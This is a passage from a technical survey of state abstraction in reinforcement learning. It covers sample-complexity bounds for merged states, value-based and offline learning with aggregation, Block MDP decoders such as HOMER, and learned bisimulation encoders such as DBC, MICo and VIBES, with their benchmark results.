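η_R and η_T are the largest differences in reward and in the probability of entering any one group, and T is roughly the time an optimal policy's average reward takes to settle. The return in the theorem is an average, but the lemma behind g compares totals over T steps. With T = 20, ten groups, equal rewards and η_T = 0.001, g is 1.9 and the penalty is 5.7 out of a possible 20.

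The theorem also assumes that the agent knows T, that merged states have the same deterministic reward, and that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever fixed policy it follows. The three-state chain also violates this last condition, because an agent that always goes left never leaves the first state.

### How much experience the merge saves

The bound turns into a number of tries. Starre and colleagues show that

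m ≥ 8(n ln 2 + ln(1/κ))/ε²

tries of each pair keep the total error below ε with probability at least 1 − κ. The bound for independent samples, which gave 6,100 and 2,000 tries per pair in the first section, has a 2 in place of the 8.

The factor of four comes from the proof, not from the dependence between samples. Once X_i is fixed, Z_i can take only two values, which are 2 apart. A sharper form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses the distance between the extremes instead of the largest absolute value, and gives e^(−mε²/2), the same exponent as for independent samples. The table uses a total error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent per pair, as before. The second task is the 15 × 15 Four Rooms grid, where the PAC abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150.

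| Task | Without merging | Merged, published bound | Merged, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworld, 40 states to 10 | 740,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Four Rooms, 200 states to 150 | 22.7 million | 51.3 million | 12.8 million |

Under either bound, merging reduces the experience needed on Upworld. On Four Rooms, merging more than doubles the number of tries required under the published bound, and even under the sharper bound it saves less than half of the tries. These counts cover only the estimation error, so any approximation error is additional.

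Some earlier guarantees assume independent samples, but data collected online are not independent. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek point out this problem in their survey, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, for the 2014 algorithm by Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, which selects from a library of abstractions while acting. They add that the algorithm's proof builds on an earlier proof that contains an error, so its analysis is invalid. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee also assumes independent samples, which a simulator could supply.

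### Learning values instead of a model

An agent can also learn Q-values for groups directly, without a model. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, analyse AQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning that does this in episodes of H steps. At each step of the episode, it merges state-action pairs, rather than states, into M cells. Two pairs may share a cell if their Q* values differ by at most ε, however much their transitions differ.

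AQ-UCB starts every estimate at H, the highest possible return, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Each update adds a bonus to the observed reward and the estimated value of the next state. For the i-th update of a cell, the bonus is

2H^1.5 √(ln(HK/δ)/i) + ε,

where K is the number of episodes and δ the failure probability. The first part makes up for limited data and shrinks as the cell collects visits. The second part makes up for the merge, because the pair that the agent happened to visit may be worth ε less than another pair in the same cell. It never shrinks, and the designer has to know ε to set it.

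With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes is at most

24√(H⁵MK ln(3HK/δ)) + 12√(2H³K ln(3/δ)) + 3H²M + 6εHK.

The first three terms grow no faster than √K, so the average loss per episode from them goes to zero as K grows. The last term, the approximation error, grows in proportion to K and adds at most 6ε per step for as long as the agent acts.

That limit does not grow with H. Dong and colleagues note that the best known limits for several other algorithms are of order εH per step. The difference comes from which visits each estimate reflects. The home example from the section on lost reward failed because nearly all the weight was on a state the agent never visited. An agent that samples past episodes uniformly from a replay buffer can create the same situation, because old visits remain in the average long after it has stopped making them. Dong and colleagues cite a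 proof that such a buffer can lead to a loss of order εH per step.

AQ-UCB learns only from the latest episode. Its learning rate for the t-th update of a cell is (H + 1)/(H + t), so with H = 20 the hundredth update counts for 17.5 per cent of the new estimate, compared with 1 per cent in a plain average. With a plain average, the experience needed may grow exponentially with H.

Without merging, M is the number of state-action pairs, SA, and ε is zero. On Upworld, the Q* value of a move depends only on the row where the move ends, so the 120 pairs can be merged into 10 cells with no error. AQ-UCB then needs about a twelfth as many episodes to reach a given average regret as it would without merging, ignoring logarithmic factors.

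The saving is harder to guarantee against the best unmerged algorithms, whose regret grows as √(SAH³K). AQ-UCB's bound has an extra factor of H, so it is better only if merging reduces the number of state-action pairs by a factor of more than about H². With episodes of 20 steps, Upworld would need more than 130 columns instead of 4 to reach that reduction. The extra factor may come from the analysis, because Dong and colleagues' lower bound for any algorithm on merged states is of order √(H³MK).

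The merge error narrows the useful cases further. No agent can lose more than HK in total, so a regret bound is informative only below that level. Considering only the main terms, the merged bound gets there before AQ-UCB's own unmerged bound only if

√(M/(SA)) + 6ε < 1.

On Upworld, the first term is 0.29, so the merge error ε could be up to 0.12 before the two terms add up to 1. Removing a quarter of the state-action pairs, as in Four Rooms, makes the first term 0.87 and limits ε to 0.02, which is small when Q* can be as large as 100 in a 100-step episode. In the three-state chain, the merged pairs differ by about one step's reward, so 6ε exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative.

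Dong and colleagues' condition is weaker than the one required by earlier regret bounds for linear value functions. Applied to merged states, those earlier bounds require pairs in a cell to have the same value under every policy. They also grow with M^1.5, while Dong and colleagues' bound grows with √M.

### Learning from a fixed log

An agent that learns offline has a log of past transitions and cannot collect more. The log fixes the weights on the merged states, so the agent's policy no longer changes them. But these weights come from the policy that produced the log, and the agent is learning about a different policy.

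Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study how much logged data an evaluator needs to estimate the value of a given policy. When there are few states, this depends on coverage, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the log contains that state-action pair. With many states, the evaluator also has a set of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. If every candidate gives two states the same values and the log contains each state at most once, the evaluator cannot tell the two apart and can do no better than merge them. Jia and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed in the worst case then depends on coverage in the merged model.

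Merging states can make coverage far worse. In one example, an episode has H steps and each step has three possible states, 1, 2 and 3. Half the episodes start in state 3, a fraction 1/(2H) start in state 2, and the rest start in state 1. The policy under evaluation always takes the first action, which leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 3, so the policy is always in state 3 from the third step on.

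The policy that produced the log takes this action only once in H² steps. Otherwise it takes the second action, which leaves the agent in state 1 or 2 with probability one half and sends it to state 3 with probability one half. The evaluator merges states 1 and 2.

Most logged visits to the merged group are to state 1, so the first action usually seems to keep the agent in the group. With H = 20, the merged model places about 10 per cent of the evaluated policy's episodes in the group at step 19, although the true share is zero. The log has almost no data on the group at that step, because the second action removes half of the remaining episodes from the group each time, leaving only about two in a million.

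For H = 20, coverage is about 14,000 in the ground MDP and about 20 million in the merged model. For H = 40, it is about 120,000 and about 70 trillion, respectively. In general, coverage grows no faster than H³ in the ground MDP but exponentially in the merged model. An agent that could act would only have to take the first action a few times to see where it leads.

Jia and colleagues show that logs of complete episodes do not help in the worst case, even though the evaluator could follow an episode and notice that taking the first action twice in a row always leads to state 3. Their construction replaces each step with K copies. In every copy but the last, the logging policy has an even chance of taking an action that redraws the state from the log's distribution. With K = 21, the chance that a step passes without a redraw is about one in a million, so consecutive steps in the log are practically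 unrelated.

Merging states in a way that preserves the values of the policy being evaluated is therefore not enough for efficient offline evaluation, even when the log covers the ground states well. If merged states also have the same probabilities of entering each group, the merged model correctly predicts how often the policy visits each group, and coverage is never worse after the merge than before. Approximate merges fall between these cases. Jia and colleagues' result is about evaluating a given policy, so it does not by itself show how much data an agent needs to find a good policy.

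### Warning signs and remedies

Two tests need only the data that the agent records about groups. The first compares early and late data for the same group and action. If the average reward or the frequencies of the next groups differ by more than chance allows, the mix of ground states in the group has shifted and those states do not behave alike. For instance, running the merged machine earns 0.5 early on and 1 later. In a Q-learner, the same shift makes the value estimates keep moving whenever the policy changes.

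The second test sorts the visits to a group by the group that came before. In the example with groups A, B and C, about a hundred visits for each preceding group are enough to show that the next group depends on the previous one.

The three-state chain passes both tests because its estimates are steady, even though they are wrong. The only sign of trouble is that the agent has never entered the goal's group. A designer who knows the list of groups can check for groups without data. The version of R-Max that Starre and colleagues analyse continues until every group-action pair has been tried m times, so it would never finish on the chain. A goal that nobody knows about cannot be discovered from the data on groups.

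When the agent can see the ground states, a better safeguard is to count tries separately for each state in a group. On the chain, the counts would show m tries of the action "right" from the first state and none from the second. The survey by Starre and colleagues describes an algorithm by Ortner that builds its own groups and merges states only if it has tried them about equally often, along with an example showing that this condition is necessary. Counting uses memory for every ground state but does not require the agent to learn each one separately.

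If the estimates drift, the designer can hold the policy fixed while the agent collects data. The weights then settle and the counts converge to a single abstract model, but the agent can no longer steer towards what it has not yet tried. Giving more weight to recent data, as AQ-UCB does, lets the policy keep changing. An offline evaluator can do neither, but it can check how often the policy, when run in the merged model, enters groups with few logged transitions.

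If the next group depends on the previous one, the agent can remember the previous group. In the example with groups A, B and C, this is enough to identify the ground state. But remembering it splits A into two groups, so the agent loses part of the savings from merging. More generally, an agent that sees only groups faces a partially observable MDP, in which observations do not fully reveal the state, so it can use any method designed for that setting, such as recurrent neural networks.

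According to the survey, these methods are general and may not be the best for merged states. Merging can also help agents that already face partial observability. *Abstraction for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Starre, Katt and colleagues, 2025) found that abstraction improved performance even when the planner ran the same number of simulations as without it, because each estimate drew on more data.

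A planner can also guard against unfavorable weights by solving a robust MDP, in which an opponent can pick any transitions and rewards in the range that the merged states allow. In the home example, the opponent would always choose u, the worse of the two merged states. Leaving home would then have an estimated value of 1.62, compared with 1.8 for staying, so the agent would stay. The survey describes an algorithm of this kind, RAAM, which needs the ground MDP as an input. According to the survey, the guarantees for combining robust planning with abstraction hold only in the limit.

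## Learning the merge from images and other rich observations

The methods so far need states that the agent can recognise when it returns to them. For a robot with a camera, sensor noise, shadows and lighting make each image different from all earlier ones. If the robot treated every image as a state, it would get only one sample from each state, while the bounds above require thousands. The robot therefore has to learn φ from the same experience it uses to learn how to act.

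Theorists have worked out conditions under which an algorithm provably finds the right groups. In practice, researchers usually train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and hope that images of the same situation get similar codes.

### Few hidden states behind many images

Theoretical work usually models this problem as a Block MDP, which Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) defined and named in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. The environment has a small number of hidden states and moves between them as in an ordinary MDP. The agent sees only an observation, such as an image, drawn at random from the current hidden state's own distribution. The defining assumption is that no observation can come from two different hidden states, so a perfect decoder f* exists that maps each observation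 to the state that produced it.

Under this assumption, the images form an MDP. The chance of seeing image x′ after taking action a at image x is the chance of moving from f*(x) to f*(x′) times the chance that f*(x′) produces x′, so it depends on x only through f*(x). If rewards also depend on x only through f*(x), merging all images of each hidden state is an exact bisimulation and loses no value. Without the assumption, two different corridors could produce the same image, and the agent would need memory to tell them apart.

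An agent that knew the decoder f* could run R-Max or Q-learning on the hidden states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual bounds then hold with the number of hidden states in place of S, so the remaining question is how many samples it takes to learn f*.

### Grouping images by where they came from

Du and colleagues divide each episode into H steps, with at most M hidden states at each step and K actions. Their algorithm learns the decoder one step at a time, and uses the decoder for one step to build the next:

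1. Run policies that together reach every hidden state of the previous step, take a random action, and record the decoded state, the action and the image that follows.
2. Train a function to predict, from the new image alone, which state and action came before it.
3. Cluster the images whose predictions are close. Each cluster is a hidden state.
4. Count the transitions between clusters and plan, for each new cluster, a policy that reaches it as often as possible. These policies supply the data for the next step.

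Suppose that at the previous step the agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and can go left or right. Going right leads to the hall from both rooms. Going left leads to the kitchen from A, and to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability from B. If the agent tries the four combinations of room and action equally often, an image of the kitchen came from A-left with probability 2/3 and from B-left with probability 1/3. An image of the hall came from A-right or B-right with probability 0.4 each, and from B-left with probability 0.2.

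The best least-squares prediction of a yes-or-no event is the event's probability given the input. An image holds no information about its origin beyond the hidden state that produced it, so the best prediction is the same for every image of the kitchen, regardless of the light. The lists of probabilities for the kitchen and the hall have a total absolute difference of 1.6, out of a possible 2, so the clustering step can separate the two rooms.

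### Why the number of images drops out

This procedure uses images only in its second step, which is ordinary supervised learning. The number of examples needed to pick a good function from a set of candidates G grows with ln|G|, not with the number of possible images, which can be infinite. If transitions are deterministic, the algorithm finds a policy for reaching each hidden state after about M²K²H ln|G| episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With three hidden states per step, four actions, ten steps and a million candidate functions, that is about 20,000 episodes.

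With random transitions, the bound remains polynomial but becomes very large. The regression needs about M⁴K⁴H ln|G|/(εμ³ × margin²) episodes per step, where μ is the best achievable chance of reaching the hardest hidden state, the margin is the smallest distance between two lists of origins, and ε is the tolerated shortfall in reaching each state. The theorem also requires ε to be very small. If μ is 0.5 and the margin is 1.6, the same small problem needs more than 10¹¹ × ln|G| episodes per step. Du and colleagues say the exact dependence can probably be improved.

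The guarantee holds only if the candidate set contains a function that gives the right answer for every image, the agent can find the best-fitting candidate, every hidden state is reachable, and any two hidden states have different origins.

The term ln|G| can also reintroduce a dependence on the number of images. If the candidates include every way of assigning N images to three hidden states, ln|G| equals N ln 3. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs Block MDPs with so many possible decoders that the logarithm of their number grows exponentially with the episode length, and an agent almost never sees the same observation twice. No algorithm can learn a good policy efficiently there, even if it can restart from states spread across the task. A small set of hidden states therefore helps only if the designer also knows something about how images relate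 to them, for example that similar images usually show the same state.

Du and colleagues tested the method on a "combination lock" of H steps with three hidden states at each step. Two of the four actions keep the agent on a path to the reward, and the other two lead to a dead end for the rest of the episode. In one version, an observation consists of three numbers that identify the state and H random bits, so with H = 50 each state can appear in about 10¹⁵ forms. They also ran tabular Q-learning directly on the hidden states. It could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes, because random exploration stays on the path with probability one half at each step. Their method received only the observations and needed exponentially fewer episodes. Q-learning failed even with the perfect merge, so much of the gain came from the policies that deliberately reach each state.

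### Telling real transitions from impostors

Origins alone cannot distinguish every pair of hidden states. Suppose an action always leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, whatever the agent did before. The rooms have identical origins, so the margin is zero and the guarantee does not apply, even if the best action differs between them.

*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removes this condition by using kinematic inseparability. Two observations are kinematically inseparable if every action leads from both to the same next observations with the same probabilities, and if both have the same probability of having followed each preceding observation-action pair, whatever the distribution over those pairs. The definition does not use rewards.

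The paper's algorithm, HOMER, learns groups by training a classifier to tell real transitions from fake ones. To make each training example, it collects two transitions and, with equal probability, either stores the first as real or replaces the first's final image with the second's and stores the result as fake. The classifier receives the earlier and later images only as codes that can each take N values.

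The classifier's best possible answer is p/(p + ρ), where p is the chance that the earlier image and action lead to the later image's hidden state, and ρ is that state's share of all final images. In the two-room example, the kitchen makes up 0.375 of the final images. A kitchen image is real with probability 1/1.375, or 0.73, after A-left. The probability is 0.57 after B-left and 0 after either move to the right. These probabilities are the same for every kitchen image, so the classifier can give all kitchen images one code without predicting any worse.

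HOMER then learns a policy for reaching each code of the later image and moves on to the next step. It puts the two coin-toss rooms in one group, which does no harm to exploration: no policy can reach one room more often than the other, so a policy that reaches the group as often as possible does the same for both rooms. The final, reward-seeking policy reads the image itself and can still act differently in each room. HOMER's classifier needs on the order of

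(N⁶|A|³/η³) × (N²|A| + ln(|Φ|H/δ))

samples per step, where η is a lower limit on how reachable the hidden states are and |Φ| is the number of candidate decoders. The number of images is again absent, and so is the margin.

### Later results on Block MDPs

Both algorithms assume a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) explains that this assumption matters because learning in Block MDPs is computationally intractable in general. It includes the problem of learning an arbitrary classifier, which is already intractable. Later work therefore measures difficulty relative to supervised learning. The 2025 paper reports that learning in a Block MDP without access to the hidden states is strictly harder than the corresponding supervised regression problem, so a good image classifier is not enough by itself.

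*Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead clusters observations by the transitions between them, using techniques for finding communities in networks. Pooling the data in a cluster reduces the variance of the value estimates, but clustering errors carry over into those estimates. The method needs observations that recur, so it suits a large catalogue of items better than camera images.

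A moving background causes trouble for all these methods. Suppose a video of 1,000 frames plays behind a robot. The current frame helps predict the next image, so each pose of the robot becomes 1,000 hidden states. HOMER's sample bound grows as N⁸, so it increases by a factor of 10²⁴. This case can be described by an exogenous Block MDP, the model that Luo and colleagues use in their experiments. Each hidden state has a part that matters and a noise part that evolves by itself and never affects the reward. Bisimulation merges all 1,000 frames because they change neither the reward nor the part that matters. The neural methods below aim for that merge.

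### Turning continuous states into a table

Asadi and colleagues' method for continuous states, described in the section on many tasks, trains a network to assign each state a probability of belonging to each of a fixed number of groups. The training data are states and the actions that an already competent policy took in them. Training adjusts the groups to make those actions as likely as possible when the agent chooses an action from the group alone. With several source tasks, states end up in the same group if the good policies treat them alike in every task.

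In Puddle World, the agent crosses a square in small noisy steps while avoiding puddles. The experiment trained on three of the four goal corners with at most 81 groups and tested on the fourth. Q-learning on the groups reached the new goal reliably after a few episodes, while Q-learning with a linear function of the position never did. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft with small thrusters, and the experiment removed the reward hints that guide the ship towards the landing pad. Q-learning on the groups landed safely in more than half of its attempts after about 250 episodes and in four out of five by episode 500. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the experiment changed the gravity. The linear learner did as well as Q-learning on the groups, so this simple task did not need the groups.

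The source policies must already solve similar tasks, and the episode count leaves out the training needed to learn them. The grouping also resembles merging states that share a best action, the loosest of the five criteria, under which Q-learning can settle on a bad policy, though Asadi and colleagues did not see this happen. Their bound on the lost value does not guarantee against it, because the proof has the same flaw as the proof of the apprenticeship learning bound.

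### Distances that a network can learn

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and four co-authors introduced in 2020, brought the bisimulation metric to images. It uses the version for a single policy and trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes equals the behavioural distance between the images. For two images with codes z₁ and z₂, rewards r₁ and r₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, the loss is

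( ‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z₁, a₁), P̂(· | z₂, a₂)) )².

The first term is the current distance between the codes, the second is the difference in the rewards the agent received, and the third is the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. A second network, P̂, predicts each next code as a Gaussian distribution. W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, measures the distance between these Gaussians. When their coordinates are independent, W₂ equals √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²), where μ is the mean and σ the spread, so it can be computed without solving a transport problem.

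For example, suppose two observations have rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, their predicted means are 1 apart with equal spreads, and γ = 0.99. The target distance is 0.2 + 0.99 = 1.19. If the codes are 2 apart, the loss is 0.81², or 0.66, and training pulls them together. Two images of the same pose with different backgrounds should earn the same reward and lead to similar codes, so their target distance falls towards zero.

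DBC's test became the standard one. Zhang and co-authors used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, swing up a pole or reach a target. They replaced the plain background with natural videos in grayscale, and the lack of color turned out to matter. The agent learned with one set of videos and was tested on another.

MICo, by Pablo Samuel Castro and three co-authors (2021), removes the Wasserstein distance altogether. It draws one next state for each of the two states, independently, and uses the distance between those:

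U(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ E[U(s′, t′)].

MICo compares two states using independently drawn next states. The agent already has these in its memory, so each update needs only two stored transitions. However, a state can then be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step or a room that gives no reward. With γ = 0.9 the rooms are 10 apart, and two independent draws differ half the time, so the state is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 away from itself. MICo allows for this by defining the distance between codes as the average of their lengths plus a multiple of the angle between them, which is positive even for identical codes. SimSR, a method from 2022, uses one minus the cosine of the angle instead, so identical codes are at distance zero.

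### How much the distance contributes

Agents of this kind contain several parts that shape the encoder, but early papers mostly reported the total score. In 2025, Luo and colleagues studied the parts separately. They compared five methods that learn a distance with two that do not, SAC and DeepMDP. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard agent that trains its encoder only through its value estimates. DeepMDP adds two losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the next code (self-prediction). The comparison covers 370 configurations, with state vectors as inputs in 20 tasks, images in 14, and several kinds of noise.

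DBC did worst throughout. SimSR did best on most tasks with state vectors. RAP, a 2022 method with its own form of the reward difference, did best on most image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task.

Luo and colleagues then chose six tasks with state vectors and added layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each code to a standard range. The table shows scores averaged over the six tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000.

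| Agent | Learns a distance | Predicts the next code | Score without layer normalization | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with bounded codes | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalization, DeepMDP matches SimSR without using a learned distance. SimSR scales its codes to length 1, so its lead without layer normalization may come from that scaling rather than from its learned distance. DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a distance loss added, and it scores less than half as much as DeepMDP. Removing self-prediction from a simplified SimSR also lowered its scores considerably.

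One test isolated the distance loss by training a separate encoder on data collected by a SAC agent, without letting the encoder influence the agent. Trained only on a distance loss, the encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than when trained only on self-prediction. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the results further. Most of the gain on these tasks therefore comes from self-prediction and normalization. RAP's lead on images is the strongest evidence that the distance itself helps, but the isolated test used only state vectors.

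The comparison also weakens the older evidence, because grayscale video was hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. A good score on grayscale video is therefore weak evidence that a method filters out the background. Independent random noise in every background pixel was the hardest of the image settings. When the test backgrounds differed from those in training, coloured video was much harder than grayscale, and every method failed on still images, perhaps because an encoder can't learn to ignore a background that never moves.

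### Changing the reward difference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the bisimulation metric fails because its reward term, which compares the average rewards of two states, is too crude. In their example, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states, and the rewards are 0 and 1 in both. The average rewards are equal, so the distance is zero, even though the policy uses different actions in the two states.

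Their version draws an action in each state, takes the difference between the two rewards, and then averages over the draws, which gives 0.5 in the example. They also replace the fixed discount, which weighs rewards against next states, with a weight c that the agent learns. During training, they use distances between state-action pairs instead of distances between states.

They added the old and new forms to DrQ-v2, an agent that trains on randomly shifted images, and ran nine control tasks for a million steps.

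| Agent | Average score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 |
| With MICo, original / revised | 298 / 527 |
| With SimSR, original / revised | 311 / 513 |
| TACO, which uses no bisimulation distance | 560 |

The original distances made DrQ-v2 worse, and the revised ones made it better. The explanation for this improvement is less convincing than the scores. Under the revised definition, a state in the example also has a reward difference of 0.5 from itself, because two independent draws of the action can differ. The new reward term therefore separates the two states from each other no more than it separates each state from itself. In tests on three tasks, removing either the learned weight or the encoder for state-action pairs usually lowered the score, which suggests that the improvement came from these components. The results for the distance methods average only three runs,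 and the scores for DrQ-v2 and TACO come from another paper. These tasks also had ordinary backgrounds, so they do not test whether the revised distance filters out distractions.

### Bisimulation without a distance

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train a network directly on the two conditions of bisimulation, on rewards and on next groups. Their method, VIBES, changes how Dreamer learns. Dreamer is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Its encoder has to retain enough to redraw each image, including the leaves on the trees behind a road.

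VIBES drops the redrawing. At each step it rewards the encoder for

log p̂(reward | code, action) + log p̂(next code | code, action) − log p̂(next code | full history).

The last predictor is an adversary that receives all past images and actions. If the code lacks something that helps predict the next code, the adversary predicts better than the model and the encoder incurs a penalty. Neither can predict a truly random event, so the encoder incurs no penalty for recording one. Freed and colleagues prove that if the network can make both predictions exactly and the data cover all histories and actions, the best solution groups histories by an exact bisimulation.

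An encoder that kept the whole history would also satisfy these terms, so they don't require it to discard information. VIBES encourages merging by using codes with length 1 and a fixed amount of added noise, which limits how much information they can carry.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite, where the background video, the robot's colour and the camera angle change. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and then evaluated it with unseen background videos.

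| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, another bisimulation method | 599 |
| VIBES network trained to redraw images | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

About two-thirds of the gain over reconstructing images comes from predicting rewards and next codes instead, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' result for self-prediction. The rest comes from the adversary. Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter least when transitions are deterministic and the images show the whole state, because its term is then a constant. The adversary also made learning more reliable. In a simulated task where a robot arm turns a tap, two of six runs without it failed to learn.

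That task and a second one, lifting a cube, used photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. A large DreamerV3 scored 851 and 607 on the two tasks, and VIBES scored 757 and 562 with about a third of the parameters. The differences were not statistically significant. A large enough network can thus act well while using some of its capacity on the background, and merging states mostly reduces the network size needed.

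VIBES also merged states that differ only by a rotation. In a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, it gave similar codes to scenes where the arm and target had rotated together around the arm's base. The same torques work in each scene, so the states are bisimilar without any renaming of actions.

Huang and colleagues apply the same approach to skills that last several steps. Their inputs are state vectors, and noise again limits the information in a code. On a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, skills of 20 steps with a code of 56 bits preserved the robot's position better than skills of 5 steps with 121 bits. A network reconstructing the position from the code explained 98 per cent of the position's variance with the longer skills and 90 per cent with the shorter ones. On six tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data, the method succeeded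 60 per cent of the time on average, while HIQL, the best agent that learns without a model, reached 71 per cent. In a separate comparison on five mazes, ALPS, a planner that searches a graph of clustered states, succeeded more often than the skill-based method on four. Without its graph it did worse on all five, so in these mazes searching a graph helped more than planning with long skills alone.

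### What the theory covers for a trained network

The bounds on lost reward from the earlier sections hold for any φ, including one that a network computes, but they depend on the largest error over all states. A designer with a finite dataset can measure only an average error over the images in it. If the predictions are exact for 99 per cent of images and off by 10 for the rest, the average error is 0.1, but the worst-case bound must use 10. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound uses averages, but a designer cannot check it in advance either.

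The Block MDP guarantees account for limited data through the term ln|G|, where G is the set of candidate functions. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With this value, the bound requires about 3 × 10¹⁰ episodes even in the easy deterministic example. Networks usually need far fewer examples than such counts suggest, but these theorems do not explain why. The theorems also assume that training finds the best-fitting function, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

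Luo and colleagues point out further gaps in learned distances. The full bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to images that differ only in background. The version for a single policy does so only if the policy ignores the background, and even an optimal policy may not. Suppose two actions have equal Q*, but one gives a reward now and the other gives a slightly larger reward later, and the policy picks between them by the colour of the wall. Two images of the same pose with different wall colours then have different rewards and a positive distance. In practice, the rewards also come from stored data that older policies collected, and the predicted next codes are only approximate.

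Even with imperfect networks, the VIBES objective equals a constant minus the sum of the predictors' errors and the information about rewards and next codes that the code misses. Training therefore reduces the missing information as far as the network allows. Freed and colleagues do not derive a bound on lost value from this, and the noise in their codes makes an exact bisimulation unattainable.

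### Testing a learned grouping

No bound guarantees the encoder's quality, so a designer has to test it. In a simulator, the most direct test is to hold the task state fixed and change everything else. Freed and colleagues took 10 trajectories of the reaching arm and rendered each over 10 background videos. The encoder's codes hardly changed when only the video differed, but changed clearly when the trajectory did.

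Luo and colleagues turn this into a number, the denoising factor. It compares the average distance between codes of the same task state under different noise, Pos, with the average distance between codes of randomly chosen images, Neg:

(Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos).

If the averages are 0.5 and 2, the factor is 0.6. A perfect encoder scores 1, and one that cannot separate noise from content scores about 0. The factor depends on the policy that supplies the images, and a policy that keeps returning to similar states can inflate it, so a fair comparison uses the same images for every encoder. An encoder can also score high while losing information the agent needs. For example, one that kept a cart's position but not its speed would score 1.

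When nobody can redraw the scene, the designer can use a test that takes less work: encode a set of images, find each image's nearest neighbours from other episodes, and check what they have in common. With 88 background rooms, about 1 per cent of neighbours would show the same room by chance. In the cube task, the figure was 8 per cent for VIBES and 41 per cent for DreamerV3, so DreamerV3's codes group images largely by room.

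The designer can check what the codes retain by training a small network to recover known quantities from them, such as joint angles or the position of a target, as Huang and colleagues did. Another test, based on VIBES's adversary, needs no labels. The designer trains one predictor on the code and another on the full history, and if the second predicts rewards better on new data, the code is missing something relevant to reward. If the codes form clusters, the checks from the previous section also apply, such as sorting the visits to a cluster by the cluster that came before.

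A designer considering a distance loss should train the same agent without it, keeping the same normalization and self-prediction, and compare the two on coloured videos that neither has seen. Judging by Luo and colleagues' evidence, the simpler agent will often do as well. When rewards are rare, using the distance also risks collapsing the codes to nearly a single point.

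## Checking what the merge has thrown away

The tests at the end of the previous section check an encoder against the current task. A merge can pass them and still discard information that a later task needs.

Some merges join states that a person would tell apart but that are equivalent for the task. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) gives the example of a 3 × 3 grid where the agent is rewarded for entering the right-hand column. Any sequence of moves earns the same rewards from the top left cell as from the bottom left cell, so an agent that knows only its column can do as well as one that knows its exact cell.

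Other merges join states whose difference affects the reward, either in the current task, as with the worn and repaired machine, or in a later one. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes a robot that pours coffee and should treat two mugs with slightly different patterns almost alike. If someone later asks for coffee in one specific mug, a robot that has merged the two can only guess which to fill.

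Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) prove in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that a merge can lower the best achievable value only if it joins two states that some better policy treats differently. A designer can therefore trace any such loss to particular pairs of states.

### Every merge depends on a reward

In a version of Lehnert and Littman's grid, each move that ends in the right-hand column earns 1. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Bisimulation merges the nine cells into three states, one for each column. From the top left corner, always moving right gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, with or without the merge.

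Now suppose the three cells in the middle row are blue and the rest are white. Colour does not affect the first task, and the merge removes it along with the row. A second task gives a reward of 1 for each move that ends on a blue cell. From the top left corner, the best plan is to move down once and then keep moving into the left-hand wall, which gives a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 10.

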